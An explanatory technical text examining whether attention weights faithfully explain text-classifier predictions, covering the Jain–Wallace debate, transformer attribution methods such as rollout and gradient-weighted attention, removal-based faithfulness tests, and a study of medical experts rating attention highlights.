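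They also trained eight LSTMs from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from the random start alone. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied a lot on diabetes records without the diagnosis. That variation makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less extreme, but it is also a problem for users. If two equally good classifiers agree on a prediction but highlight different words, the explanation depends partly on the random start.

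To find alternatives that a model could really learn, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention. For each text, it minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\parallel\alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ marks the new model and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions (for two classes, the change in probability), KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. With $\lambda$ at zero, the new weights ended up close to the original ones, with divergences of 0.04 to 0.10, which suggests that the learned weights are not arbitrary.

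With a larger $\lambda$, the weights moved much further. On IMDB, one model was as accurate as the original, with an F1 score of 0.905, but relied on very different attention weights, with a divergence of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that such results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, although they show that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search exaggerated how easy it is. The IMDB model is arguably better evidence for Jain and Wallace's view than anything in their own paper, because it counters the objection that no model would learn such weights.

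Wiegreffe and Pinter's main evidence in favour of attention is in the bottom rows of the table. They imposed fixed attention weights on the simple model and trained the rest of it. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM's weights raised the simple model's score from 0.863 to 0.905, while the alternative weights lowered it to 0.700. Anaemia was an exception, perhaps because its alternative weights were closer to the originals. On diabetes, the alternative LSTM was itself a worse classifier (0.690), which may explain part of the drop.

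The ordinary weights therefore tend to fall on words that are useful for the task. This counts in their favour, but the words' usefulness to a second model doesn't show that the LSTM relied on them. The alternative IMDB model also classified well, and its weights were a poor guide to useful words. A user who saw only the shaded text and the class probabilities couldn't tell for sure which kind of model had produced them. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in *Is Attention Explanation?* that researchers later trained accurate models whose attention misrepresented which words they used.

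### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter's best-known argument is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The table lists the steps in Jain and Wallace's argument and Wiegreffe and Pinter's position on each.

| Jain and Wallace's claim | Wiegreffe and Pinter's position |
|---|---|
| Faithful weights should rank words much as gradients and leave-one-out scores do. | They don't challenge it. |
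| In LSTMs, attention agrees with these measures only weakly. | They find the evidence convincing. |
| If the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. | This holds only if a prediction can have just one explanation. |
| Very different weights often leave the prediction unchanged. | Often true, but a trained model might never produce those weights. |

Calling the weights *the* explanation implies that the model had to attend to those words to reach its prediction. The alternative weights show that this is false for many texts, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that these alternatives should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

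*An* explanation could mean a true but partial description of what the model computed. In the film review at the start of this section, "boring" contributed 0.5 × −4 = −2 to the score. Attention on "short" could have given the same total, but the model didn't do that calculation, so the description of "boring" is still true. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right about this. However, "plot" had the same attention weight as "boring" and contributed nothing. A description that includes the $s_t$ values would be a partial explanation, but a display of the weights alone is not.

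Wiegreffe and Pinter also cite definitions under which an explanation need only be a plausible reconstruction of a decision. Under these definitions, several explanations of the same decision can coexist, and the way to test them is to ask people whether they are plausible, which none of the three 2019 papers did. Attention can count as an explanation by this standard, but the standard is weak. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool, which shaded sensible words whenever the classifier was right, would also meet it.

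Much of this argument is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether another word would have changed the prediction. The leave-one-out comparison tests this directly, and neither side disputes its results for LSTMs.

Other researchers have since questioned judging attention by its agreement with other measures. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Neely and colleagues (2021), who found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods and concluded that agreement is a poor test. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* offers a proof that transformers cannot represent the additive models on which many such methods rely. In an additive model, each word adds its own fixed amount to the score. These are good reasons not to treat any one method's scores as the truth. They matter less for leave-one-out, which measures how deleting a word changes the model's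 output, though the deletion can leave an unnatural sentence.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

In the LSTM, all the information the classifier gets from the text passes through one weighted sum. If all the attention moves from "boring" to "short", the vector at "boring" no longer reaches the output. In BERT, the classification token has already collected information in the 11 layers before the last one, and the residual connection carries that information past the last attention step. Changing the last layer's attention weights could therefore affect the output less than in an LSTM.

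Changing the attention weights in a lower layer alters the vectors from which every later layer computes its own queries, keys and weights. So Jain and Wallace's experiment, which varied the weights and held the vectors fixed, has a direct counterpart only in BERT's last layer. Even there, the classification token has 12 rows of weights instead of one.

A transformer also has no single list of weights to test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes attention rollout, a common way to produce one. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

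$$\tilde{A}^{L}=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{A^{(\ell)}+I}{2}$$

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, so it can attribute up to half of each new vector to other positions, far more than the estimates for BERT-like models mentioned earlier. A bad result for rollout could therefore come from this assumption rather than from the attention weights.

Whether attention explains a prediction also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that attention over a single text works like a set of gates, each scaling one word's vector up or down, and concluded that such weights don't explain the model's reasoning. For tasks with a second text, such as natural language inference or translation, altering the learned weights seriously damaged performance, and attention agreed better with other measures. The comparison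 with gates also doesn't hold for self-attention, the kind transformers use.

The follow-up *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also supports this. It tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and natural language inference, but the method did not produce different attention weights on those tasks. Most of the alternative weights that a model can learn thus come from single-text classification. Film reviews may be one of the least favourable cases for attention, and a good result on sentence pairs would be weak evidence about them.

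One weakness of attention in LSTMs probably carries over to transformers, since BERT's vectors also mix information from the whole text. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who trained LSTMs to keep the vectors for different words more distinct and found that attention became more faithful. Goyal and colleagues found that BERT's vectors grow more alike from layer to layer, so rearranging its last-layer attention weights may well change little. The LSTM experiments can't confirm this prediction about transformers.

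Recent papers often don't check whether Jain and Wallace's findings apply to transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* cites the findings in a discussion of transformers and concludes that they fundamentally undermine attention displays as faithful explanations. That conclusion may be right, but the cited experiments used other models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the earlier tests as mostly concerning "encoder models". Many readers will now take that to mean BERT, but Jain and Wallace's main encoder was an LSTM.

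### Where the argument stands

Bibal and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2022 and found no common basis for settling it. Most papers tested one or two tasks, with different models and ideas of a good explanation, and few considered models with several attention heads. They also discuss Grimsley and colleagues (2020), who argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between attention and the output from the rest of the model. Bibal and colleagues see more promise in adjusted forms of attention, such as versions that keep only the part that affects the output, and in training attention to match words that people mark as relevant.

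Whether attention counts as explanation was still contested in 2026, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. Yet *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, claims a consensus that attention maps give at least "an" explanation of a model's inner workings. There is no consensus that these explanations are faithful, and the weaker claim that they are plausible cannot support conclusions about what a model has learned.

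*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also treats attention as "an explanation", in this case for a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. But it tests this view by removing the sentences with the most attention and measuring how the predictions change. This is a much better use of the argument, because it makes a general claim about attention testable on a particular model. Serrano and Smith's experiments suggest repeating the test with random sentences and with those that gradients rank highest.

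*Attention Meets Posthoc Interpretability* gives the critics some support. It analyses a simple attention-based model mathematically and finds that attention weights give quite different results from post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. It concludes that post-hoc methods can capture more useful information, despite their limitations. This is a reason for a tool that already has the classifier loaded to show saliency scores or the effects of deleting words beside the attention weights.

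## Tests of attention in transformer classifiers

The 2019 papers mostly tested recurrent networks, so they didn't settle how well attention explains BERT's predictions. Later experiments on transformers usually remove the words that a method ranks as most important and measure how far the class probability falls. In BERT, raw attention does better than an arbitrary ranking. Methods that combine attention with gradients usually do better than raw attention, as do methods that mask words directly.

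### Removing the highest-ranked words

Suppose a classifier gives the film review a probability of 0.71 for "negative", and a method ranks "bor" and "##ing" highest. If masking those two tokens lowers the probability to 0.33, the drop of 0.38 is the method's comprehensiveness. If masking everything else lowers the probability to 0.65, the drop of 0.06 is the method's sufficiency. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

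*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) applied both measures to BERT models fine-tuned on film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News). SHAP and a closely related method did best on all three datasets. SHAP estimates a word's importance by masking many combinations of words and averaging the effect of adding that word back. Attention weighted by gradients came next, and raw attention was notably weaker.

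SHAP had an advantage because it computes its scores by masking words, as the test does. The gradient-weighted methods don't mask words, so their lead over raw attention is more informative than SHAP's. One of them did about as well as SHAP with only one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, also tested raw attention, using the weights in BERT-base's last layer. They removed 10% to 90% of the tokens from each review, once starting with the most attended tokens and once with the least attended. Their summary of the fall in class probability was 0.42 for most-attended-first and 0.13 for least-attended-first on Amazon reviews, and 0.39 and 0.25 on SST-2. The two orders should give about the same result if attention is unrelated to importance, so the weights carry some information about which words matter.

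### Large weights that transmit little

Raw attention weights mislead partly because of attention to special tokens. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's separator tokens receive over half of all attention in the middle layers. They also found that heads in the early layers attend heavily to the classification token, and heads in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. A user who inspects the last few layers may therefore find the full stop shaded more darkly than "boring".

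The weights in each row must add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Clark and colleagues suggest that this weight goes to the separator. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator. The researchers also considered whether the separator collects a summary of the text for other heads to use, which seems unlikely because separators give over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

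To measure what a head really draws from a token, Kobayashi and colleagues multiply the attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_j\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector multiplied by the head's part of the output matrix. The table shows an invented example in which the classification token attends to only two tokens.

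| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "bor" | 0.20 | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The separator has four times the weight of "bor" but contributes half as much. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern throughout pretrained BERT, where the large weights on special tokens and punctuation mostly shrank to small contributions after the correction. Weight and length were negatively correlated for the classification token (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), though less strongly than for separators. In a translation model, the corrected values also matched words to their translations more accurately than the raw weights did.

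The length of a vector still doesn't measure its effect on a class's score. If this head fed a one-layer classifier whose row of *W* for "negative" was (1, 0), the separator would add 0.24 to that class's score and "bor" would add nothing. The correction measures how much a token changes the vector at the receiving position, but that change may not affect the choice between classes.

### Weights that aren't unique

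In the LSTM example, each word contributed one number to a total, so it was easy to find other weights that gave the same total. A BERT head averages value vectors of 64 numbers, so any new weights must keep 64 totals the same and still add up to 1, which makes 65 conditions. If a text has more than 65 tokens, each row has more weights than there are conditions, so the weights can change without changing the head's output.

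In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that infinitely many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output, and so the same class probabilities. For a text of 128 tokens, each row of attention weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions. This result is stricter than Jain and Wallace's, whose altered weights only had to keep the prediction within 0.01. However, the proof doesn't establish that the alternatives rank the words differently, and they might all be close to the original weights.

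Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the remainder effective attention. Effective attention is identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, so the correction would leave the ten-token film review unchanged. The two diverge as texts get longer. In Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the correction removed the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' result.

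*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter do, that the proof ignores how a transformer generates its weights. When the queries, keys and softmax are taken into account, uniqueness depends heavily on the length of the keys, and shorter keys may make the weights more identifiable. Effective attention also has a practical drawback, since its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version whose weights are nonnegative and do add up to 1.

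The lack of unique attention weights within a head is a minor problem for a short review. It matters more for long documents, where the displayed weights can include a large component that has no effect on the head's output.

### From positions back to words

Brunner and colleagues measured how much the vectors in BERT's deep layers mix information from different words. They used gradients to estimate each input token's contribution to each vector. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own at 30% of positions.

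These percentages depend on the measure, and the vector-based estimate in the section on Attention Flows implies much less mixing per attention step. Brunner and colleagues also found that a simple trained transformation could recover the original token from 93% of last-layer vectors. This partly supports DeRose and colleagues' assumption that tokens keep their identities, but a vector can be recognisable as "film" and still contain a lot of information from the rest of the review.

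Attention rollout, whose formula appears in the previous section, is meant to trace attention weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced the method in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* and averaged each layer's attention over its heads before applying it.

The table shows invented weights for two layers and three tokens.

| Row | Classification token | "plot" | "boring" |
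|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, "plot" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Layer 1, "boring" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Rollout, classification token | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Averaging the first row with the matching row of the identity matrix gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In layer 1, the same averaging gives "boring" a weight of 0.20 in the classification token's row, 0.40 in the row for "plot" and 0.90 in its own row. The rollout value for "boring" is therefore 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.33. The top layer's raw weights put "plot" far ahead, but rollout ranks "boring" first because the position of "plot" had already taken in information from "boring" in layer 1.

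Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and ranked the words by how much the correct answer's probability changed. The rank correlation was 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. The improvement is large, but in this task one word, the subject, usually determines the answer.

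The result was much weaker for sentiment, where the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13 for a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. When Han and colleagues tested BERT-base by removing the highest-ranked tokens first, rollout did worse than raw attention on three of four datasets. On SST-2, removing the tokens that rollout ranked lowest reduced the class probability more than removing those it ranked highest.

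Like the raw weights, rollout ignores the length of value vectors, so attention to a separator counts in full at every layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the layers, not of how the model's vectors change. A tool that labels rollout values "influence on the prediction" overstates what they measure.

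### Making the scores depend on the class

Raw attention and rollout are the same whichever class the user asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, address this with a calculation that starts from a chosen class. It assigns a relevance of 1 to that class and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step according to how much each input contributed. It then combines the relevance $R_b$ in each layer $b$ with the gradient of the class score:

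$$\bar{A}_b=I+\mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla A_b\odot R_b\right)^{+},\qquad C=\bar{A}_1\bar{A}_2\cdots\bar{A}_B$$

The gradient $\nabla A_b$ measures how fast the class score would change with each attention weight. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, the plus sign means setting negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads. $B$ is the number of layers, with layer 1 nearest the output. The classification row of $C$ gives the score of each token.

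In the one-layer classifier from the first section, "bor" and "short" had equal attention weights but opposite effects on the score for "negative", and the gradients show this difference. The gradients of the score with respect to the two weights are the tokens' dot products with that class's row of *W*, 4 and −2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore gives the token's contribution, and setting negative values to zero leaves only "bor". For "positive", the gradients would come from another row of *W*, so the same weights could produce a different ranking.

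Grad-SAM uses this simpler product of weights and positive gradients, without the relevance step, and so does Eggen and colleagues' most successful attention-based method. They describe their method in terms of Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors, but show that the formula reduces to the classification row of the product, summed over layers and heads.

The following table compares what each correction takes into account.

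| Method | Length of value vectors | Mixing in lower layers | Residual connection | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × vector length | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effective attention | Partly, in long texts | No | No | No |
| Rollout | No | Approximately | Always half | No |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Partly, through gradients | Approximately | Yes, at a fixed weight | Yes |

Chefer and colleagues ran removal tests of their method only on images. For text, they compared BERT's highest-scoring tokens with passages that people had marked as reasons for a film review's rating, and their method matched these passages better than raw attention or rollout did. This comparison tests plausibility, which may be unrelated to what removal tests measure. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found almost no correlation between agreement with human markings and success in removal tests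 (below 0.04 in each of three models).

Han and colleagues supply the missing removal test for text. In each cell, the first number summarises the fall in class probability when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first, and should be large. The second summarises the fall when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first, and should be small.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
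| Raw attention | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.09 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.16 |
| Rollout | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.05 / 0.71 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.71 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.12 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.46 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.43 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.06 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.74 / 0.05 |

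Chefer and colleagues' method beats raw attention on every dataset in both orders, although the margin is small except on IMDB. Its rankings also change with the class. When Han and colleagues compared each method's rankings for two different classes, Kendall's tau was only 0.06 to 0.34 for Chefer and colleagues' method. It was 1.00 for raw attention and rollout, which do not take the class into account.

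Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues' own method, performs best by a wide margin. It compares a text's vectors with those of texts that clearly don't belong to the class, then weights the differences by gradients and attention. It repeats this with many comparison texts, tests each resulting ranking by removing tokens, and keeps the rankings that lower the probability most. Part of its lead in a removal test therefore comes from this selection.

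The attention × gradient row is odd because the method ranks tokens in nearly reverse order of importance. Reversing its ranking would swap the two numbers in each cell and bring it roughly level with Contrast-CAT. A sign error could cause this, for instance if the code took gradients of the classifier's loss, which falls as the score of the correct class rises. Grad-SAM would then keep the products with the wrong sign, which would explain why it trails raw attention here even though gradient-weighted attention did well in Eggen and colleagues' tests. If so, multiplying attention by gradients may work about as well as the more elaborate Contrast-CAT.

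Neither comparison includes LIME. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested it on a small decision model, where LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, both did better than deleting one word at a time. LIME would probably beat raw attention on BERT as well, but this is an inference from separate experiments on different models.

### Attention against gradients in generative models

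Gradient-based methods don't always perform best. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven generative models of up to 8 billion parameters on SST-2, IMDB, AG News and e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so a ranking no better than chance should score about 50%.

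Attention scored below 50% in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and gradients in 14. On SST-2, attention's win rates ranged from 45% to 68% and averaged 57%, which is better than chance but hardly reliable for a particular sentence. On IMDB, the rates ranged from 44% for GPT-2 to 95% for Qwen.

Many of the failures with gradients came from function words at the start of a sentence. In one example, gradients picked out "a" and "movie" while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The result doesn't contradict the BERT experiments, because those multiplied attention by gradients instead of ranking tokens by gradients alone. But a tool's developers can't assume that switching from attention to saliency will improve the display, so they have to test both on the model they use.

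### Does removal test the explanation or the model's reaction to strange text?

In removal tests, as in deleting a word by hand, the class probability may fall just because the remaining text is unnatural. Researchers have several replies to this objection.

Basu and Chakraborty compare removing words in the order given by each ranking with removing words at random. If random removals damage the text just as badly, that damage probably doesn't explain why a ranking outperforms them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because removing adjectives may disturb a sentence differently from removing a random mixture of words.

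Another reply is to replace words instead of deleting them. Basu and Chakraborty used replacements from other texts, excluding words that strongly indicate a label. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with replacement, while the rate for gradients stayed near 83%, so the choice of procedure changed which method ranked higher. For Qwen on the same dataset, attention's win rate was about 77% with both procedures.

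In five of the 28 combinations, changing the procedure moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. Replacement isn't clearly the better procedure. It keeps the length of the text, but one example reads "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than a text with gaps. They sensibly recommend reporting both results and treating a large difference between them as uncertainty.

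*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports a more reassuring result for mask tokens. On e-SNLI, replacing words with masks instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.66 to 0.58, but methods that test combinations of words still outperformed deleting single words and random rankings. The comparison covered only 100 examples and didn't include attention.

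A more thorough solution is to train the model on incomplete texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes that were part of the model's training. Basu and Chakraborty object to a related approach, F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes an existing model on altered texts before testing it, because the result then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the one people use. Including masked texts in the classifier's original fine-tuning would avoid this objection, but it wouldn't help with a classifier already in use.

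The measures can disagree even on natural text. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem. When either of two words is enough for the prediction, as in "The plot was boring and dull", ranking "boring" first can give good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness.

### What a caption for raw weights can claim

A caption can always report the weights themselves, as in "In layer 12, 55% of the classification token's attention went to the position of 'boring', averaged over heads." This example says "position" because the vector there also contains information from other words. The weights don't show that "boring" contributed 55% of the prediction or that it favoured "negative", so the caption shouldn't claim either.

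If a removal test were run on the same classifier, the caption could include a general claim such as, "On 500 test reviews, masking the most attended fifth of the tokens lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.12 for random tokens." Those numbers are invented, but a result like this would justify using attention to choose which words to examine first. It would not justify a claim about any one review, because an average can include many reviews where attention is highest on the wrong words.

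A claim that this prediction depends on "boring" needs to be tested on this review. For a text of ten tokens, masking each of the eight ordinary tokens in turn takes only eight extra predictions. A tool with the classifier loaded could run them and show the results beside the attention weights.

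## A study with medical experts

Removal tests measure how a classifier reacts to missing words. Carvallo and colleagues (2025) instead asked five medical experts from different disciplines whether they found highlighted words helpful. Each expert labelled 200 abstracts of medical articles by study type. An interface showed them a classifier's predicted probability and, in all but one condition, highlighted words by attention. The experts rated the probability as useful and the highlighted words as much less so.

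### The interface and the ratings

Sorting articles by study type is routine in evidence-based medicine, where a systematic review of many trials is usually stronger evidence than a single trial. The types in the study included systematic reviews, broad syntheses, randomised trials and non-randomised trials. The classifier was XLNet, a transformer from 2019 that resembles BERT but learned by predicting the words of a text in many orders. Carvallo and colleagues reported that it classified the articles accurately.

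Carvallo and colleagues averaged XLNet's final-layer attention weights over the heads to get one score per word. They displayed the scores as background colour, text darkness or bars. A fourth condition had no highlighting.

On a five-point scale, the highlighted words had average ratings between 1.57 and 2.58, depending on the display, with bars rated lowest. The predicted probability averaged above 4.0 in every condition, more than 1.4 points higher than even the best-rated highlights. One unusual expert could not account for this gap. If one expert had given every probability a 5 and every highlight a 1, the other four would still have rated the probability almost 0.8 points higher on average.

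Study type may be hard to judge from highlighted words. "Randomised" can appear in the abstract of a randomised trial, in a systematic review of ten such trials, and in a non-randomised study that lists the lack of randomisation as a weakness. An expert who sees the word shaded still has to read the sentence around it. In easy cases, such as an abstract that opens with "This systematic review", an expert hardly needs the shading. The low ratings might therefore not apply to a task like classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where a single word is often enough to identify the class.

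### Why the experts disliked bars

The low ratings for bars surprised Carvallo and colleagues, because bars are the most exact of the three displays. They cite visualisation researcher Munzner's principle of visual effectiveness, which favours the features that people judge most accurately. People compare lengths better than shades. If one word has a weight of 0.06 and another 0.02, people can see that the first bar is about three times as long, but few could read that ratio from two shades of yellow.

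Carvallo and colleagues describe background colour and text darkness as more intuitive, which may well be true but mostly restates the experts' preference. A more specific explanation is that the experts didn't need to compare exact values. To label an abstract, they had to find and read the sentence that revealed the study type. Colour and darkness change the appearance of the words themselves, so a reader can find a word and read it in one step. Bars add a second set of marks, which the reader has to match to the words.

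Research on text highlighting gives this explanation some support. In *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*, Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) ranked nine techniques by how well they make words stand out, and larger type came first. According to Johnson's slides of the same title, 45 people in the experiment had a limited time to find as many as possible of 20 words highlighted at random in a display of 673. Background colour also did well, perhaps because it covers a larger area than coloured letters do.

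However, Strobelt and colleagues tested only highlighting that is either on or off, whereas attention gives every word a value. An abstract full of faint shades may not guide the eye nearly as well as 20 bright yellow words. An interface that highlighted only the five highest-scoring words would be closer to their experiment and might have received better ratings than either colour or bars.

People who prefer colour may still misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with random shading and asked how important one word was to the model. At the same shade, people rated very short words as less important than words of about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger patch of colour. By this pattern, "RCT" (randomised controlled trial) would look less important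 than "placebo" even with an equal score. People also judged each shade relative to the others in the sentence.

In a later experiment with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues found that bars removed the effect of word length, though not most of the other distortions. Bars also led people to rate words as less important overall. That could explain part of the bars' low score in the medical study, since a word that seems less important to the model may also seem less worth highlighting. But participants rated importance to the model in one study and usefulness to the reader in the other, and crowdworkers reading short sentences may not behave like doctors reading abstracts.

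The experts' ratings are therefore a reason to expect complaints about bars, but only a weak reason to avoid using bars. A developer could use colour to help users find words and show the exact number when they hover over a word.

### Workload and the number of experts

The workload ratings also favoured the interface without highlighting. The experts rated their own performance highest with it, at 61.6, and their frustration lowest, at 27.8. Workload questionnaires usually use scales from 0 to 100. This preference may be because shaded words distract readers from the rest of the text, which is annoying if those words are irrelevant.

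With only five experts, though, one person can noticeably change these averages. If one expert reported 50 points more frustration in one condition for an unrelated reason, the average for that condition would rise by 10. The order of the conditions can also affect the ratings. In Schuff and colleagues' first experiment, ratings of importance kept rising over all 150 sentences as people got used to the display. Researchers usually deal with this by varying the order, but five people can't be divided evenly among four starting conditions.

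The usefulness ratings look more solid because the five experts labelled 1,000 abstracts between them. That number can mislead, since 200 ratings from one person mostly reveal that person's taste in more detail. Suppose researchers want to know how much better experts in general like colour than bars. If $P$ experts each give $m$ ratings to each display, the standard error of the difference (roughly how far the measured value tends to be from the true one) is

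$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{Pm}}$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much experts differ in their preference for one display over the other, and $\sigma$ measures how much one expert's ratings vary between abstracts. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 1.2. With five experts who each give 50 ratings per display, the standard error is 0.42. Doubling the number of abstracts reduces it only to 0.41, while doubling the number of experts reduces it to 0.29.

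Bars scored about one point lower than the best-rated display. Two of the five experts could account for that gap by rating bars 2.5 points lower, even if the other three had no preference. Even if all five preferred colour, that would be weak evidence about other experts, because five people choosing by coin toss would all agree one time in 16.

Carvallo and colleagues report that perceived helpfulness varied significantly with the display. How far this applies to other experts depends on how the analysis treats repeated ratings from one person. Schuff and colleagues used a model that allows each participant and each sentence to have a different general level of rating and a different response to features such as word length. This keeps one generous rater or one odd sentence from being mistaken for an effect of the display. The model works much better with 50 participants than with five,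 because it has to estimate from the data how much people differ.

### One score per word

The ratings also depend on how Carvallo and colleagues turned XLNet's attention into scores. They averaged over heads, which can hide a head that matters, as the section on display choices explains. They also don't say which row of the averaged matrix the scores came from.

If the classifier reads only the classification token's final vector, as BERT's does, that token's row of attention weights is the one to display. If Carvallo and colleagues instead averaged the weights each token receives over all the rows, then for an abstract of 300 tokens, 299 of those rows had no effect on the predicted study type. The experts would then have been right to find the highlighted words unhelpful, but displaying only the classification token's row might have helped them more.

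This mistake is easier to make with XLNet than with BERT because XLNet places the classification token at the end of the text. A script written for BERT takes the first row, which in XLNet belongs to the first piece of the first word, or to a padding token if the software pads the start of shorter texts to make a batch equally long. The display would still look normal because every row adds up to 1. There is no evidence that this happened in the study, but anyone repeating it should print the token for the chosen row.

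Even with the right row, a usefulness rating would measure plausibility more than faithfulness. In Schuff and colleagues' first experiment, one person was asked how important a full stop was to the model and rated it only 3 out of 7, although it was shaded red, because they couldn't see why it would matter. BERT's heads often give large weights to punctuation, and if XLNet's do too, some of the words and marks on the experts' screens would have looked pointless. An expert would reasonably give such a display a low rating whether or not the weights reflected how the classifier works.

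The study therefore can't separate three explanations for the low ratings. Attention may be a poor guide to the classifier's evidence, the scores may have come from an unsuitable row, or the classifier may have used evidence that makes little sense to doctors. Two more conditions would have helped. One could display shuffled scores, which the SAVIS comparison also lacked, and the other could show the words whose removal changes the probability most. If experts gave those words low ratings too, the problem would probably not be specific to attention.

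### What a rating above 4 means

The high rating for the predicted probability makes sense because it is a single number that is quick to read, and it is attached to a study type, so the expert also sees the classifier's answer. Highlighted words only indicate where to look. Since XLNet was accurate, its answer would usually have matched the expert's own, which was probably reassuring.

The ratings measure perceived usefulness, and the study does not report an effect on the accuracy of the experts' labels. Suppose the classifier labels 190 of 200 abstracts correctly. One expert copies its answer every time and ends up with 10 wrong labels. Another reads the abstract closely whenever the probability is below 0.80, corrects six of the mistakes without adding any, and ends up with four. Both could rate the probability 5 out of 5, although only the second expert improved on the classifier's labels.

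The second expert still misses four mistakes because the classifier was confident about them. How well this strategy works depends on calibration. If most of the classifier's mistakes have probabilities above 0.95, a careful expert who trusts high probabilities will miss most of them, and may like the display more because it saves time.

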